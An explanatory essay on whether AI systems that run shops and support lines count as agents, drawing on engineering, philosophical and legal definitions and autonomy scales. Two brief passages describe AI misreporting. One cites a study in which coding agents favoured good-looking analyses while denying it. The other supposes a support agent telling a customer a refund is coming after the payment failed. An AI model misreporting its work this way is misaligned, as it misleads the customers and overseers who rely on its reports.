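# Are AI Agents That Run Shops and Support Lines Really Agents?

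## What it means to put an AI agent in charge

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, uses tools in a loop to pursue a task. Many early agents wrote and ran computer code. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first of these coding agents to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025. Companies now also run AI agents that answer customers, process documents and manage small shops.

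The shops have drawn the boldest claims. In April 2026 the start-up Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco, its home city, called Andon Market. The trade news site blooloop reports that the company signed a three-year lease and let an AI agent named Luna "do whatever it wanted with it". Y Combinator, one of the start-up's backers, describes the business on its *Andon Labs* profile page as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". In Fortune (2026), the founder Lukas Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had earlier worked with Andon Labs to try a smaller shop in Anthropic's offices. Its second account of that trial, *Project Vend* (2025), describes agents as "entities that can make decisions for themselves and act in the real world".

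Someone who says an AI agent is in charge of a shop or support line is making two claims. The first is that the software decides and acts, which concerns what kind of thing it is. The second is that nobody else has to, which concerns how well it does the job and how much help it gets. People can easily take evidence for one claim as evidence for both, so it helps to know what the system does before judging either.

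### The parts

Engineers make a language model by training a program on a very large body of text until it can predict well how a text continues. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, the software picks one and adds it, and the process repeats. Further training steers the continuations towards useful answers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, attributes much of the recent progress in AI agents to further training of this kind in multi-step planning and tool use.

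Once training ends, the model keeps no memory of its own from one use to the next. It has what training left in its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the text it receives, which must fit in its context window. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), compares the context window to working memory and the weights to long-term knowledge that only more training can change.

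Everything else comes from the scaffold, the software around the model. The scaffold supplies the instructions. It can also save notes in a file and paste them back into the text later, which is how an AI agent keeps track of a job that lasts for weeks. The office shop needed such notes because, according to the earlier account in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the full history of the business would have overwhelmed the context window. A model can only produce text, so it cannot open a database or move money itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a stretch of text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives details such as an order number. The scaffold finds the call, runs it and adds the result to the text. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) stresses how much power this gives the scaffold, which determines what enters the model's context next.

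Engineers have not settled on a name for that software. Many call it a "harness", and some keep "scaffold" for the parts assembled before a run starts. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) observes that the two overlap in practice, because the software keeps rebuilding those parts during the run. This report uses "scaffold" for all of it.

### One refund, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an online clothes shop has put an AI agent on its support line. Before any customer writes in, the staff have given the scaffold a page of instructions and four tools for looking up orders, searching the shop's policies, issuing refunds, and passing cases to a person. A customer named Maria writes that the zip on her raincoat broke on the second day and that she wants her money back. Her order number is 4417.

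The scaffold joins the instructions, the tool descriptions and Maria's message into one text and sends it to the model. The model continues the text with a tool call to look up order 4417. This call is only text until the scaffold picks it out and queries the shop's database. The scaffold then adds the result (one raincoat, £60, delivered 12 days ago) to the text and sends it all back to the model.

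This time the model writes a call for the policy on faulty goods. The scaffold fetches the page, which allows a full refund within 30 days and requires staff approval for anything above £100. With the policy in the text, the model writes a call to refund £60 on order 4417. The scaffold itself checks that the amount is under the limit, then sends the call to the payment system, which issues the refund and returns a confirmation. The scaffold adds the confirmation to the text. The model's next continuation contains no tool call, only an apology, the amount and the number of days the bank will need. The scaffold sends this message to Maria and stops.

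The whole case took four passes through the model and three tool calls. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the same cycle for its own scaffold, with one more step that matters on long jobs. After each tool result, the software checks whether the text has grown past a set size. If it has, some of the text must be removed, possibly including a detail that a later decision needs.

The shop supplied tools and rules, but nobody wrote down the order of the steps. The text the model generated at each pass determined what happened next. Reid and colleagues use this loop of planning, acting and observing to distinguish an AI agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow. If the payment system had reported that Maria's card had expired, that line would have been added to the text, and the model might then have handed the case to a person or told Maria anyway that her money was on its way.

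A small change to the scaffold would have changed the system's autonomy without changing the model. If the approval limit had been £50, the refund would have waited for a member of staff. A program with every step fixed in advance could have handled Maria's request just as well. She would have seen no difference, which is a reason not to infer agency from a single good result.

The natural words for describing this, such as "plan" and "decide", can mislead. Reid and colleagues sensibly use "plan" to mean that an AI agent produces outputs which people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. They don't claim that the mechanism resembles human thought, or that the system has human-like understanding or intent.

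### Who refunded Maria?

There is some reason to call the model the agent, because its text determined each step. But the model could not have refunded anybody on its own. It may also be answering thousands of other companies' customers at the same moment, each in a separate context with its own instructions. If the model is the agent, then one agent is doing all those jobs at once, with no record in any of them of what happens in the others.

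The model together with its scaffold looks like a better candidate. It can look things up, keep notes and pay out money, and van Duijn and colleagues point out that a system can have an ability that the bare model lacks. In one of their cases, models that had failed to coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, played reasonably once steps for reasoning and checking were added. They compare this to the philosophical idea of the extended mind, which holds that a notebook a person reliably consults is part of that person's thinking. If the comparison holds, the saved notes are as much a part of the agent as the model is. Treating the whole system as the agent would also explain how Anthropic's shopkeeper could keep the name "Claudius" while the company replaced the model underneath with newer ones. Some scaffolds switch between several models within a task, and *From Question Answering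 to Task Completion* (2026) notes that the surrounding software then has to determine which model acts at each step.

This candidate also has a difficulty, because part of what looks like the system's good judgement is the judgement of the people who built the scaffold. The £100 limit is a decision about risk that a manager made once and software has applied ever since, so credit for its prudence belongs to the manager rather than the system.

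That leaves the company. Its money went to Maria, its policy entitled her to it, and she will complain to the company if the refund fails. Legal analysis usually stops at this layer. Shawn Bayern, in *Autonomous Organizations*, expects that if a hundred lawyers were asked whether a robot can buy a house, they would all say no, because only legal persons can own property, make contracts, sue or be sued. Bayern grants the formal point but thinks the answer is wrong in practice. An AI's title can also differ widely from its legal position. When Sherwood News phoned Luna's voice interface and asked about titles, the reply was "the AI owner of Andon Market", but Andon Labs signed the lease.

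### What people mean by "agent"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "agent", which is a product label in the software trade but has other meanings in philosophy and in law and business. In philosophy, an agent is a source of actions rather than a place where things merely happen. A child building a sandcastle is an agent in this sense and needs nobody's permission to be one. In law and business, an agent is someone who acts for a principal, as an estate agent acts for the seller of a house. Reid and colleagues define a principal as the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, and to whom people ultimately attribute the agent's actions.

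*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives the popular formula for an AI agent, agent = model + harness, and remarks that neither "model" nor "harness" has a definition of its own. The formula shows an engineer what to build and where to look for improvements, but it leaves open whether the resulting system acts in the philosopher's sense. Van Duijn and colleagues use a more demanding definition, which requires an agent to perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt how it acts.

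Reid and colleagues use the loop as their test for an AI agent, and they grant that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation have loops too. But the glossary in the same document defines agency as a capacity to act purposefully, which includes forming intentions. A system could therefore pass their test, and it would still be an open question whether it has agency.

The senses of "agent" are also easy to confuse. If a product called an agent handles refunds in a company's name, it doesn't follow that the product acts for a principal or that it is a doer of actions. It seems to act for the company because it uses the company's name, and it then seems to be a doer because only someone who acts can act for a principal. A parking meter also collects money in the council's name, but nobody infers that it acts on the council's behalf as a warden does.

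### Being an agent and being good at the job

Whether something is an agent is a separate question from how well it does its job. A woman in her first month of running a shop might order 400 chocolate eggs that arrive the week after Easter, price the umbrellas below cost and forget to pay the window cleaner. She does the job badly, but she is plainly an agent, and these count as mistakes because she was trying to do something. A ticket machine at a railway station that has sold the right ticket a million times in a row does its job better than she does hers. Hardly anyone would call it an agent, though it might qualify under the broadest view of agency.

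So whether a shop makes or loses money does not show whether its AI manager has agency. Van Duijn and colleagues take a related warning from cognitive science that a single failed test does not prove a capacity is missing. A child may fail because she misunderstood the question, and a model because of the prompt's format.

The two questions are related, though the connection needs an argument. On some accounts, agency is largely a matter of keeping to a goal as circumstances change. A system that loses track of its goal every few days would then be a poor candidate for agency as well as a poor manager.

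Reid and colleagues distinguish the ability to succeed under given conditions from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. An AI agent that settles 95 refund cases in 100 can do refunds, but if nobody knows in advance which five will go wrong, a person may still have to check all 100. This human support is part of the job, though it is easy to leave out of the description. Anthropic concedes that its shop agents needed "a great deal of human support", some of it in stacking shelves and some in rescuing them from awkward situations with customers. The rescues matter more here, because many human managers never stack shelves, but a manager who regularly needs rescuing by colleagues is not managing alone.

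### Jobs that nobody can write down in full

The more of a role someone can specify beforehand, the less competence it demands. The designer of an ordinary vending machine can list every event the machine must handle (a coin goes in, a customer presses a button, a slot is empty, a coin jams) and give each one a fixed response. If a customer wants to return a sandwich, the machine does nothing, which isn't a fault because it wasn't designed to handle returns.

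A shop manager has no such list. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in the AI's voice, describes some of one week's work: ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, making deals to sell art on consignment, and changing the staff schedule. According to the post, the AI makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and takes questions to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. The post is a useful picture of the role but weak evidence of independence, because it is the system's own account, which may be inaccurate. Gunsilius and colleagues found that coding agents sometimes favoured analyses with good-looking results while claiming that they had not.

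A job like this is an open-world role, meaning that nobody can list in advance the situations it will involve. This depends little on the equipment. Anthropic's shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for checkout, but the AI agent had to choose stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, so Anthropic could fairly call the task "far from being just a vending machine". Support lines are partly open-world, because the refund policy is a list but customers can write anything. Maria, for example, might have explained that the raincoat was the last present her father gave her, and that she would much rather have the zip mended.

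Open-world roles are hard to learn and to check because they involve long-range planning, where there is no correct answer to compare with and early errors compound. An unwise order in March may go unnoticed until June, when the storeroom is full of unsold stock. Reid and colleagues regard software engineering as an exception among the uses of AI agents, because a program can test the output and errors surface quickly.

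Whether something in such a role would be an agent depends on what agency requires, and philosophers and scientists give four main answers. The broadest is that anything that acts towards a goal is an agent. Another is that a system is an agent if crediting it with beliefs and goals is the best way to predict what it will do. A much narrower answer is that agents must maintain themselves, as living things do, and so have something to lose by acting badly. The fourth is that an agent must be able to answer for its commitments, which in Maria's case would mean answering for the promise that her £60 is on its way.

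## The view that anything acting towards a goal is an agent

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" for software since the 1970s, and most of them require little of an agent. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment" through sensors and acting on it through effectors, the parts that let it do things. A robot might have cameras for sensors and wheels for effectors. The AI agent that refunded Maria's raincoat has no cameras or wheels, but receiving order details from the shop's database can count as perceiving, and making a tool call can count as acting. The definition doesn't require consciousness, understanding or free will.

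A defender of this view can argue that an agent needs only a goal and the ability to take in its situation, act, and try something else if that doesn't work. A woman looking for her keys, a dog chasing a rabbit and a robot vacuum cleaner returning to its charger all qualify. They differ in whether they can suffer and whether anyone can blame them, which matters for how to treat them. On this view, though, those are differences between kinds of agent, and leaving them out of the definition lets one science cover animals, robots and software.

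### Keeping the payroll program out

A program must do more than perceive and act to be an agent. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if all input counts as perceiving and all output as acting, every program is an agent. They used a payroll program as their test case and wanted a definition that would exclude it.

The year before, the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings had proposed four properties of an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) summarises them: an agent runs without outside direction (autonomy), communicates with other agents (social ability), responds promptly to what it perceives (reactivity), and takes the initiative in pursuing goals (pro-activeness). Maria's AI agent has the first three, if customers count as other agents. It has some of the fourth, since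 it looked up the policy on faulty goods without being asked, though it never writes to a customer first. Wooldridge and Jennings called these four properties a weak notion of agency, and described a stronger one that adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

Franklin and Graesser were not sure that the four properties would exclude the payroll program, since it might have a graphical interface and so communicate in a limited sense. Their own definition says that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its "own agenda", and that its actions affect what it senses later. The payroll program doesn't meet this definition because its output doesn't normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then does nothing until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects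 words as the writer types might pass.

Maria's AI agent meets Franklin and Graesser's definition while it is working on her case, because its refund call produces the confirmation that it reads next. Between customers it is idle, like the payroll program, so a strict reader of "over time" could still exclude it. Franklin and Graesser allow that an animal's agenda comes from evolved drives and a program's from goals its designer gave it, so settling refunds counts as the AI agent's "own agenda" even though the shop chose it.

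Large language models (LLMs) prompted new definitions of "agent". The software developer Simon Willison collected 211 of them on Twitter before settling on one in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He includes a goal to indicate that the loop has a stopping condition. He doesn't require a user to set the goal, because in some systems one model sets it for another.

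Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still found no widely accepted definition, a year after Willison thought that people who build these systems had finally converged on one. They contrast OpenAI, which defines agents as systems that work independently on a person's behalf, with Anthropic, which defines them as systems in which the model controls its own process and tools. An AI agent that chooses its own tools but checks with the customer after every step would fit Anthropic's definition better, because it directs its own process but hardly works independently.

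### A test that engineers can run

Engineers can quickly check whether a system meets Willison's definition by reading its code, or the log of a run, and looking for a model, tools, a loop and a way for the loop to end. They don't first have to agree on what an intention is or whether a machine could have one.

Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, leave mental states out of their classification for a similar reason. The standard philosophical theory explains actions by beliefs, desires and reasons, and they consider it speculative to claim that artificial agents might develop such states. But the systems visibly behave like agents, and organisations need a way to compare them. Wissuchek and Zschech therefore build on criteria about what a system does, including three from the philosophers Floridi and Sanders: interacting with an environment,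 running without direct external control, and learning from past interactions. Someone can test for each by changing the conditions and watching what happens.

Defining agents by sensing and acting also helps engineers find faults. Franklin and Graesser observe that whether something is an agent depends on its environment, so a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in a room without light. A support agent whose database connection has failed is in a similar position. It can still write fluent replies about a customer's order, but it can't perceive anything about the order. An engineer who thinks in terms of sensors will check the connection before rewriting the agent's instructions.

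Checking "from outside" here means checking without first settling what goes on in a mind. It may still require more than the customer can see. Maria could not have told whether she was talking to an AI agent or a fixed program, but an engineer with the logs could have.

### The thermostat

A wall thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It acts over time towards a goal, and by changing the temperature it affects what it senses later, so it meets every condition in Franklin and Graesser's definition. They accepted this, placing the thermostat with the bacterium at the low end of agency and remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes".

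Some object that this view is plainly wrong because it counts thermostats as agents. A defender can reply that a classification may sound wrong and still be justified. Biologists, for example, have good reasons for placing mushrooms closer to animals than to plants, though this sounds wrong to most people. If sensing, acting and correcting towards a goal are what make something an agent, then a thermostat is a very simple agent.

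The complaint that the word "agent" is now meaningless is harder to answer. It is an exaggeration, since the definition does exclude payroll programs. But if a thermostat qualifies, we can't tell whether a system is able to run a shop from the fact that it is called an agent. Franklin and Graesser themselves thought their class was too large to be useful as it stood, and expected researchers to add conditions for particular purposes. Wooldridge and Jennings had warned, as Bent quotes them, that "agent" might become a "noise term".

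Russell and Norvig can reply that they never meant to sort the world into agents and non-agents. Franklin and Graesser quote them as calling the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". On that reading, a thermostat is an agent whenever an engineer finds it useful to analyse it as one, and there is no further question of whether it really is one. The position is consistent, but it doesn't support a company's claim to have put an agent in charge of a store, because calling the store's software an agent would only be a convenient way of analysing it, not a discovery about it.

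### Raising the bar, or dropping the word

Bent wants to keep the word and make it harder to earn. Two papers at the same AI conference both called their subject "agents", though one joined language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions and the other trained software by trial and error to play games such as hide and seek. Researchers who test "agents" without saying which kind they mean produce results that others cannot compare. Bent proposes three minimum requirements:

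- The system takes actions that change its environment in a lasting and measurable way.
- It pursues goals through planning in several steps, and adapts them to circumstances.
- It keeps an up-to-date record of the state of its environment, which lasts from one interaction to the next.

Systems that pass can then be graded on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, goal-directed behaviour, coherence over time, learning and autonomy. Simple chatbots fail, as do programs that only sort inputs into categories. A plain thermostat should fail too, since it has a fixed target and makes no plans. A robot vacuum cleaner passes with mostly low grades. Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case whose status depends on the details. Maria's AI agent issues real refunds and works in steps, but if it starts afresh with every customer, it may fail the third requirement. Adding a file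 of saved notes could then make it an agent.

The stricter test fits some of Bent's own cases poorly. Bent rejects older rule-based expert systems partly because they cannot learn, yet learning is not among the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner passes even though it cannot improve through experience. A model with tools must also show goal-directed behaviour "beyond simple pattern matching", and an engineer cannot tell from a log whether it does. Two people could watch the same refund and disagree about whether the model planned it or matched a pattern, and the engineers' definitions were meant to avoid such disputes. Bent uses the word "agenticness" to keep the proposal separate from the philosophical question of agency.

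Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, think the concept of an agent is itself the problem. They argue that a language model transforms large arrays of numbers by multiplication and other mathematical operations, and that words such as "belief" and "planning" add no mathematical detail. In their view, these words can also lead researchers to build vaguely defined mental states instead of improving the calculations. One of their examples is active inference, a theory that describes agents as acting to minimise surprise. Systems based on this theory represent beliefs and preferences explicitly, which Gardner and Baulin say can require more computation than learning directly which actions work. They call the agency of current language-model systems a "facade" and reserve full autonomy for living things that produce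 and maintain themselves.

Gardner and Baulin are right that the vocabulary can mislead. But Willison's definition hardly hides the mechanism, since it names a model, tools and a loop. The lowest level of description is also not always the most informative. A complete list of the multiplications behind Maria's refund would be accurate but useless to a manager who wanted to know whether the software had read the returns policy before paying. Gardner and Baulin also grant that talk of agents can be a useful shorthand. Their example from active inference is evidence against one way of building systems, but it doesn't show that existing systems aren't agents.

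### Agency by degrees

Another reply to the thermostat example is to treat agency as a matter of degree. A thermostat and a shop manager might both be agents, provided there is some way to say how much more of an agent the manager is.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents along four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. Goal complexity rises from a single goal pursued directly, to many subgoals that the system must balance and order, and finally to goals it generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which a system can work. On their account, a system with no goal or no ability to affect its surroundings isn't an agent, but an agent doesn't need mental states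 like those of humans.

Efficacy combines how much a system can change with where it acts, which may be in a simulation, in the world through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world. A system with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 when it works through people and 3 when it acts physically. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, scores only 1 for efficacy, with 3 for autonomy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, scores 4 for goal complexity and 3 for the other three dimensions when it has tools. A Waymo self-driving car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy, at 4 each, but lower on generality, at 2, so systems can't all be ranked on a single scale from thermostats up to people.

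*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades only autonomy, based on what is left for the user to do. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to order stock. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the order and asks the software for help with parts of it. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the work with the software and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the software asks about preferences and priorities while it plans and places the order. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the software contacts only when it is stuck or needs a purchase signed off. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs but can intervene only by switching the system off.

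Scales like this are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to rate the risks of companies' own AI agents, and traces the idea to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work.

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability, much like the approval limit on Maria's refund. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where an "intention" is loosely whatever prompts an action. Software that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. A thermostat seems to be another example.

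### Three systems on both scales

Neither framework includes ratings for a thermostat, a scripted support bot or a shopkeeper, so each entry below applies the published definitions to them. The bot offers customers a menu, gives a fixed reply to each choice and passes everything else to a person. The shopkeeper is an AI agent like Luna at Andon Market. Where an entry gives two levels, either is defensible.

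| | Thermostat | Scripted support bot | Shopkeeping AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (0–5) | 1 or 5 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Efficacy (0–5) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Goal complexity (0–5) | 1 | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Generality (0–5) | 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| User's role (1–5) | observer (5) | operator (1) or approver (4) | consultant (3) or approver (4) |

The thermostat's level of autonomy depends on what counts as all its tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give level 1 to a system that automates a single task and level 5 to one that performs all tasks without oversight. A thermostat could fit either level, because keeping the room warm is its only task and nobody oversees it. Placing its user at level 5 is also generous, because Feng and colleagues expect a system at that level to plan over long periods, and because a householder can change the setting at any time. Between changes, though, the householder only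 observes.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Russell and Norvig's remark that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. By that measure, the thermostat and the scripted bot have almost no autonomy, even if people rarely attend to them. The AI shopkeeper is harder to rate because it responds to sales figures that no designer foresaw, but most of what it knows about shops came from training.

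The strangest result is for efficacy, where the thermostat and the shopkeeper both score 3. The thermostat has tiny powers but uses them directly on the physical world, while the shopkeeper has wider powers but needs people to put the tins on the shelf. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their grid as a rough guide whose weights may need adjusting, and this seems a good place to adjust them. The grid also has no obvious column for a bank transfer, which is neither a simulation nor a physical object and may involve no people. They rated Claude with tools at 3 despite this difficulty, and the shopkeeper's score is based on that rating.

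The bot's level is hard to settle because it depends on who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer, and a customer who has to pick every step from a menu is an operator. From the company's side, the bot looks like level 4, because it handles routine questions alone and needs staff only when it gets stuck. The bot scores 0 for goal complexity if following a script isn't pursuing a goal, and 1 if getting the customer to the right answer counts as a goal.

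The shopkeeper's generality score depends on whether the rating applies to the job or the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave the Waymo car a 2 because driving is one bundle of related tasks, and shopkeeping could be seen the same way. But the model that runs the shop can also translate poetry, which would suggest a 3. The shopkeeper's score of 4 for goal complexity is based on the score for Claude with tools, and assumes that it can keep stock, prices and staffing in balance over time.

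The user's role at the shop matters most for the claim that nobody else has to make decisions. Luna reportedly takes questions to "the Board" when a tool has broken, which fits level 4, and when the strategy is unclear, which is closer to level 3. The phrase "without humans in the loop" on the start-up's profile page describes level 5.

A company could reach level 5 by removing every way for people to intervene, but the shop might then fail within a month. Feng and colleagues propose a better check, which they call an assisted evaluation. The AI agent first attempts its tasks alone. If it falls short of a pass mark, a person on standby gives approvals, then advice, and then more hands-on help, until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. They offer this as an early idea and report no results, but it would reveal human support that a design on paper can leave out.

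Grading answers the complaint that the word "agent" is uninformative. Calling something "an agent with high goal complexity whose user is a consultant" makes a claim that someone can check, and that is plainly false of a thermostat. Grading is a weaker answer to someone who thinks a thermostat isn't an agent at all. The shopkeeper's higher scores for goal complexity and generality show that it has more of something the thermostat has a little of, so a critic has to name something the thermostat lacks altogether. The critic could argue that we never need to mention goals to predict what a thermostat will do, because its wiring and the temperature are enough.

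## The view that an agent is what beliefs and goals best explain

We can predict what Maria will do if her £60 hasn't arrived by Friday without studying her brain. She believes that the shop owes her the money and she wants it, so she will probably write again. We can predict what a thermostat will do without attributing any wants to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on this difference. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals and acting sensibly on them. On his theory, any system that we can predict reliably and in detail this way has beliefs and goals, and having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

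Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with two others. From the physical stance, we predict a thing from the laws of nature and the state of its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. The design stance also suits a scripted support bot, since anyone with the script can predict its replies. A shop manager has no script, but from the intentional stance, people who know what she wants and what forecast she has heard can often guess what she will order.

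Dennett's case for asking no more than this starts from what people are made of. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes his description of a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, with no extra ingredient. If having beliefs required an extra ingredient, nobody would have beliefs. People plainly do, so having beliefs must depend on how the whole person behaves. Someone who could predict the movement of every molecule in Maria's hand, but never noticed that she wanted her money back, would have missed something true about her. For instance, he wouldn't know that she would have phoned if her email had bounced.

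According to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), theories of this kind attribute beliefs and desires to people but not to apples, because beliefs and desires explain people's behavior well and apples' behavior badly. The paper then considers language models that use new names to refer to new things, and argues that this is easier to explain by beliefs, desires and intentions than by the details of how the models work.

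### Good explanations as evidence of agency

Dennett's theory can seem to make agency depend on the observer. A customer who has never seen a support bot's script may predict its replies by asking what it wants, while the engineer who wrote the script doesn't need to. But the bot can't be an agent for the customer and not for the engineer. A follower of Dennett can answer that only the best explanation counts, which in this case is the engineer's.

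List makes a larger change to the theory by treating a good intentional explanation as evidence that something is an agent, not as what makes it one. Physicists have evidence for gravity because it explains how things move, but gravity doesn't consist in being a good explanation. On List's version, we could predict a system successfully for years and still be wrong about whether it is an agent.

List defines an intentional agent as something that can act towards goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents an outcome to bring about, or ranks several outcomes. To be an intentional agent, the system that refunded Maria would need something inside it that represents the age of her order, and something that ranks a settled case above an unsettled one.

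List's paper is mainly about free will, which he says also requires that the system have alternatives to choose from and that its beliefs and desires control what it does. A mental state controls an action, in his sense, if the system would not have acted as it did without that state, and would have acted the same way with it in similar circumstances. An engineer could test for this control by changing the delivery date in the shop's database from 12 days ago to 40, past the refund limit, and seeing whether the system still issues the refund. She could then restore the date and change the colour of the raincoat, which should make no difference.

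List concludes that we have good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. A description of their algorithms alone would leave out much of what they can do. Such a description doesn't rule out agency, just as describing people as networks of neurons doesn't show that they never make choices. He doesn't claim that any current system has free will, and he treats consciousness and moral responsibility as separate matters. He also doesn't think we need to view a thermostat or a chess computer as an agent that makes choices, since a fixed rule that takes each board position to the next explains the chess computer equally well.

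List suggests that an AI system might qualify as an agent if it is so complex that other kinds of explanation are impractical. But explaining it by beliefs and goals also has to succeed. Nobody can predict a storm molecule by molecule, yet forecasters gain nothing by attributing beliefs and goals to it.

List also argues that being idle between customers would not disqualify Maria's AI agent. He compares such systems to hibernating animals, whose agency is only dormant. He takes the agent to be the whole AI system rather than the computer that runs it. He also counts well-organised companies as agents, so Maria may have dealt with one agent working inside another.

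Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose a minimal notion of agency that also starts with action based on beliefs and desires. They add that the actions must be coherent given the system's model of the world, and that someone must be able to trace their causes.

### Beliefs kept in a file

In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing AI systems have beliefs and desires, namely language models whose scaffold supplies memory and planning. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory that includes a job, relationships and goals. The software records what the inhabitant observes as English sentences. The language model rates how important these memories are, selects the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan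 for the day, which it can revise as things happen.

One resident had a backstory that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every other resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that without the goal, little would connect this long series of conversations or explain why a party gradually took shape.

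Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then apply the main theories of belief and desire to the case. On one common theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and the party planner had that disposition. Interpretationists such as Dennett ask whether attributing beliefs and desires makes sense of the behaviour, and here it does. Representationalists set a stricter test, on which a belief must be an internal state that has content, causes behaviour and works roughly as common sense expects. The stored English sentences, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe as the inhabitants' language of thought, seem to qualify because they have meanings and change what the inhabitants do.

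Two theories of belief are less favourable to the view that AI agents have beliefs. If believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, a system without consciousness would be a borderline believer at best. And if beliefs are whatever a scientific theory of human cognition takes them to be, a system structured so differently from the human mind may have none. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge both theories but argue that most theories don't tie belief to consciousness.

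An AI shopkeeper with saved notes resembles the party planner, but a sentence in its notes isn't automatically a belief. Suppose the notes include "never sell below cost" and the system sells below cost all week. The note then doesn't help us predict what the system does, so by Dennett's standard the system lacks that belief. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly asks whether language models have robust dispositions to act. One successful party is weak evidence that they do, because a model's training text describes many parties. A better test would be to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes to suit the goal.

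### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a definition: an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. A firm that sets prices to make a profit would set different ones if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water as well as a plug, but it wouldn't adjust to a wider pipe.

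The rock shows that behaviour that fits a goal isn't enough to make something an agent. Orseau and colleagues earlier proposed a formal version of the intentional stance, which counts a system as an agent if an objective compactly describes what it does. Kenton and colleagues object that this version considers only actual behaviour, so it might count the rock as an agent.

They illustrate their own definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so stepping right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and stepping left 30%. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten instead, the percentages swap, and a mouse that is after cheese will start stepping left once it has had enough trials to learn this. It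 should also step left if the cheese is back on the right but the ice has become so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

In the mathematical version, a diagram contains the events (the mouse's step, its position and whether it gets the cheese) and the rules that produce them. An algorithm changes one rule while holding the others fixed, and draws an arrow from that rule to the mouse's decision rule if the decision rule changes in response. Further experiments separate goals from means. If the mouse's position stops affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice, which would show that it cared about position only as a way to get the cheese. If its steps stop having any effect, it should also stop adapting to where the cheese is, and if it kept adapting, it would not be doing so to get the cheese.

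Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy. Real shopkeepers don't always do this, so one poor reaction wouldn't show that a shopkeeper isn't an agent.

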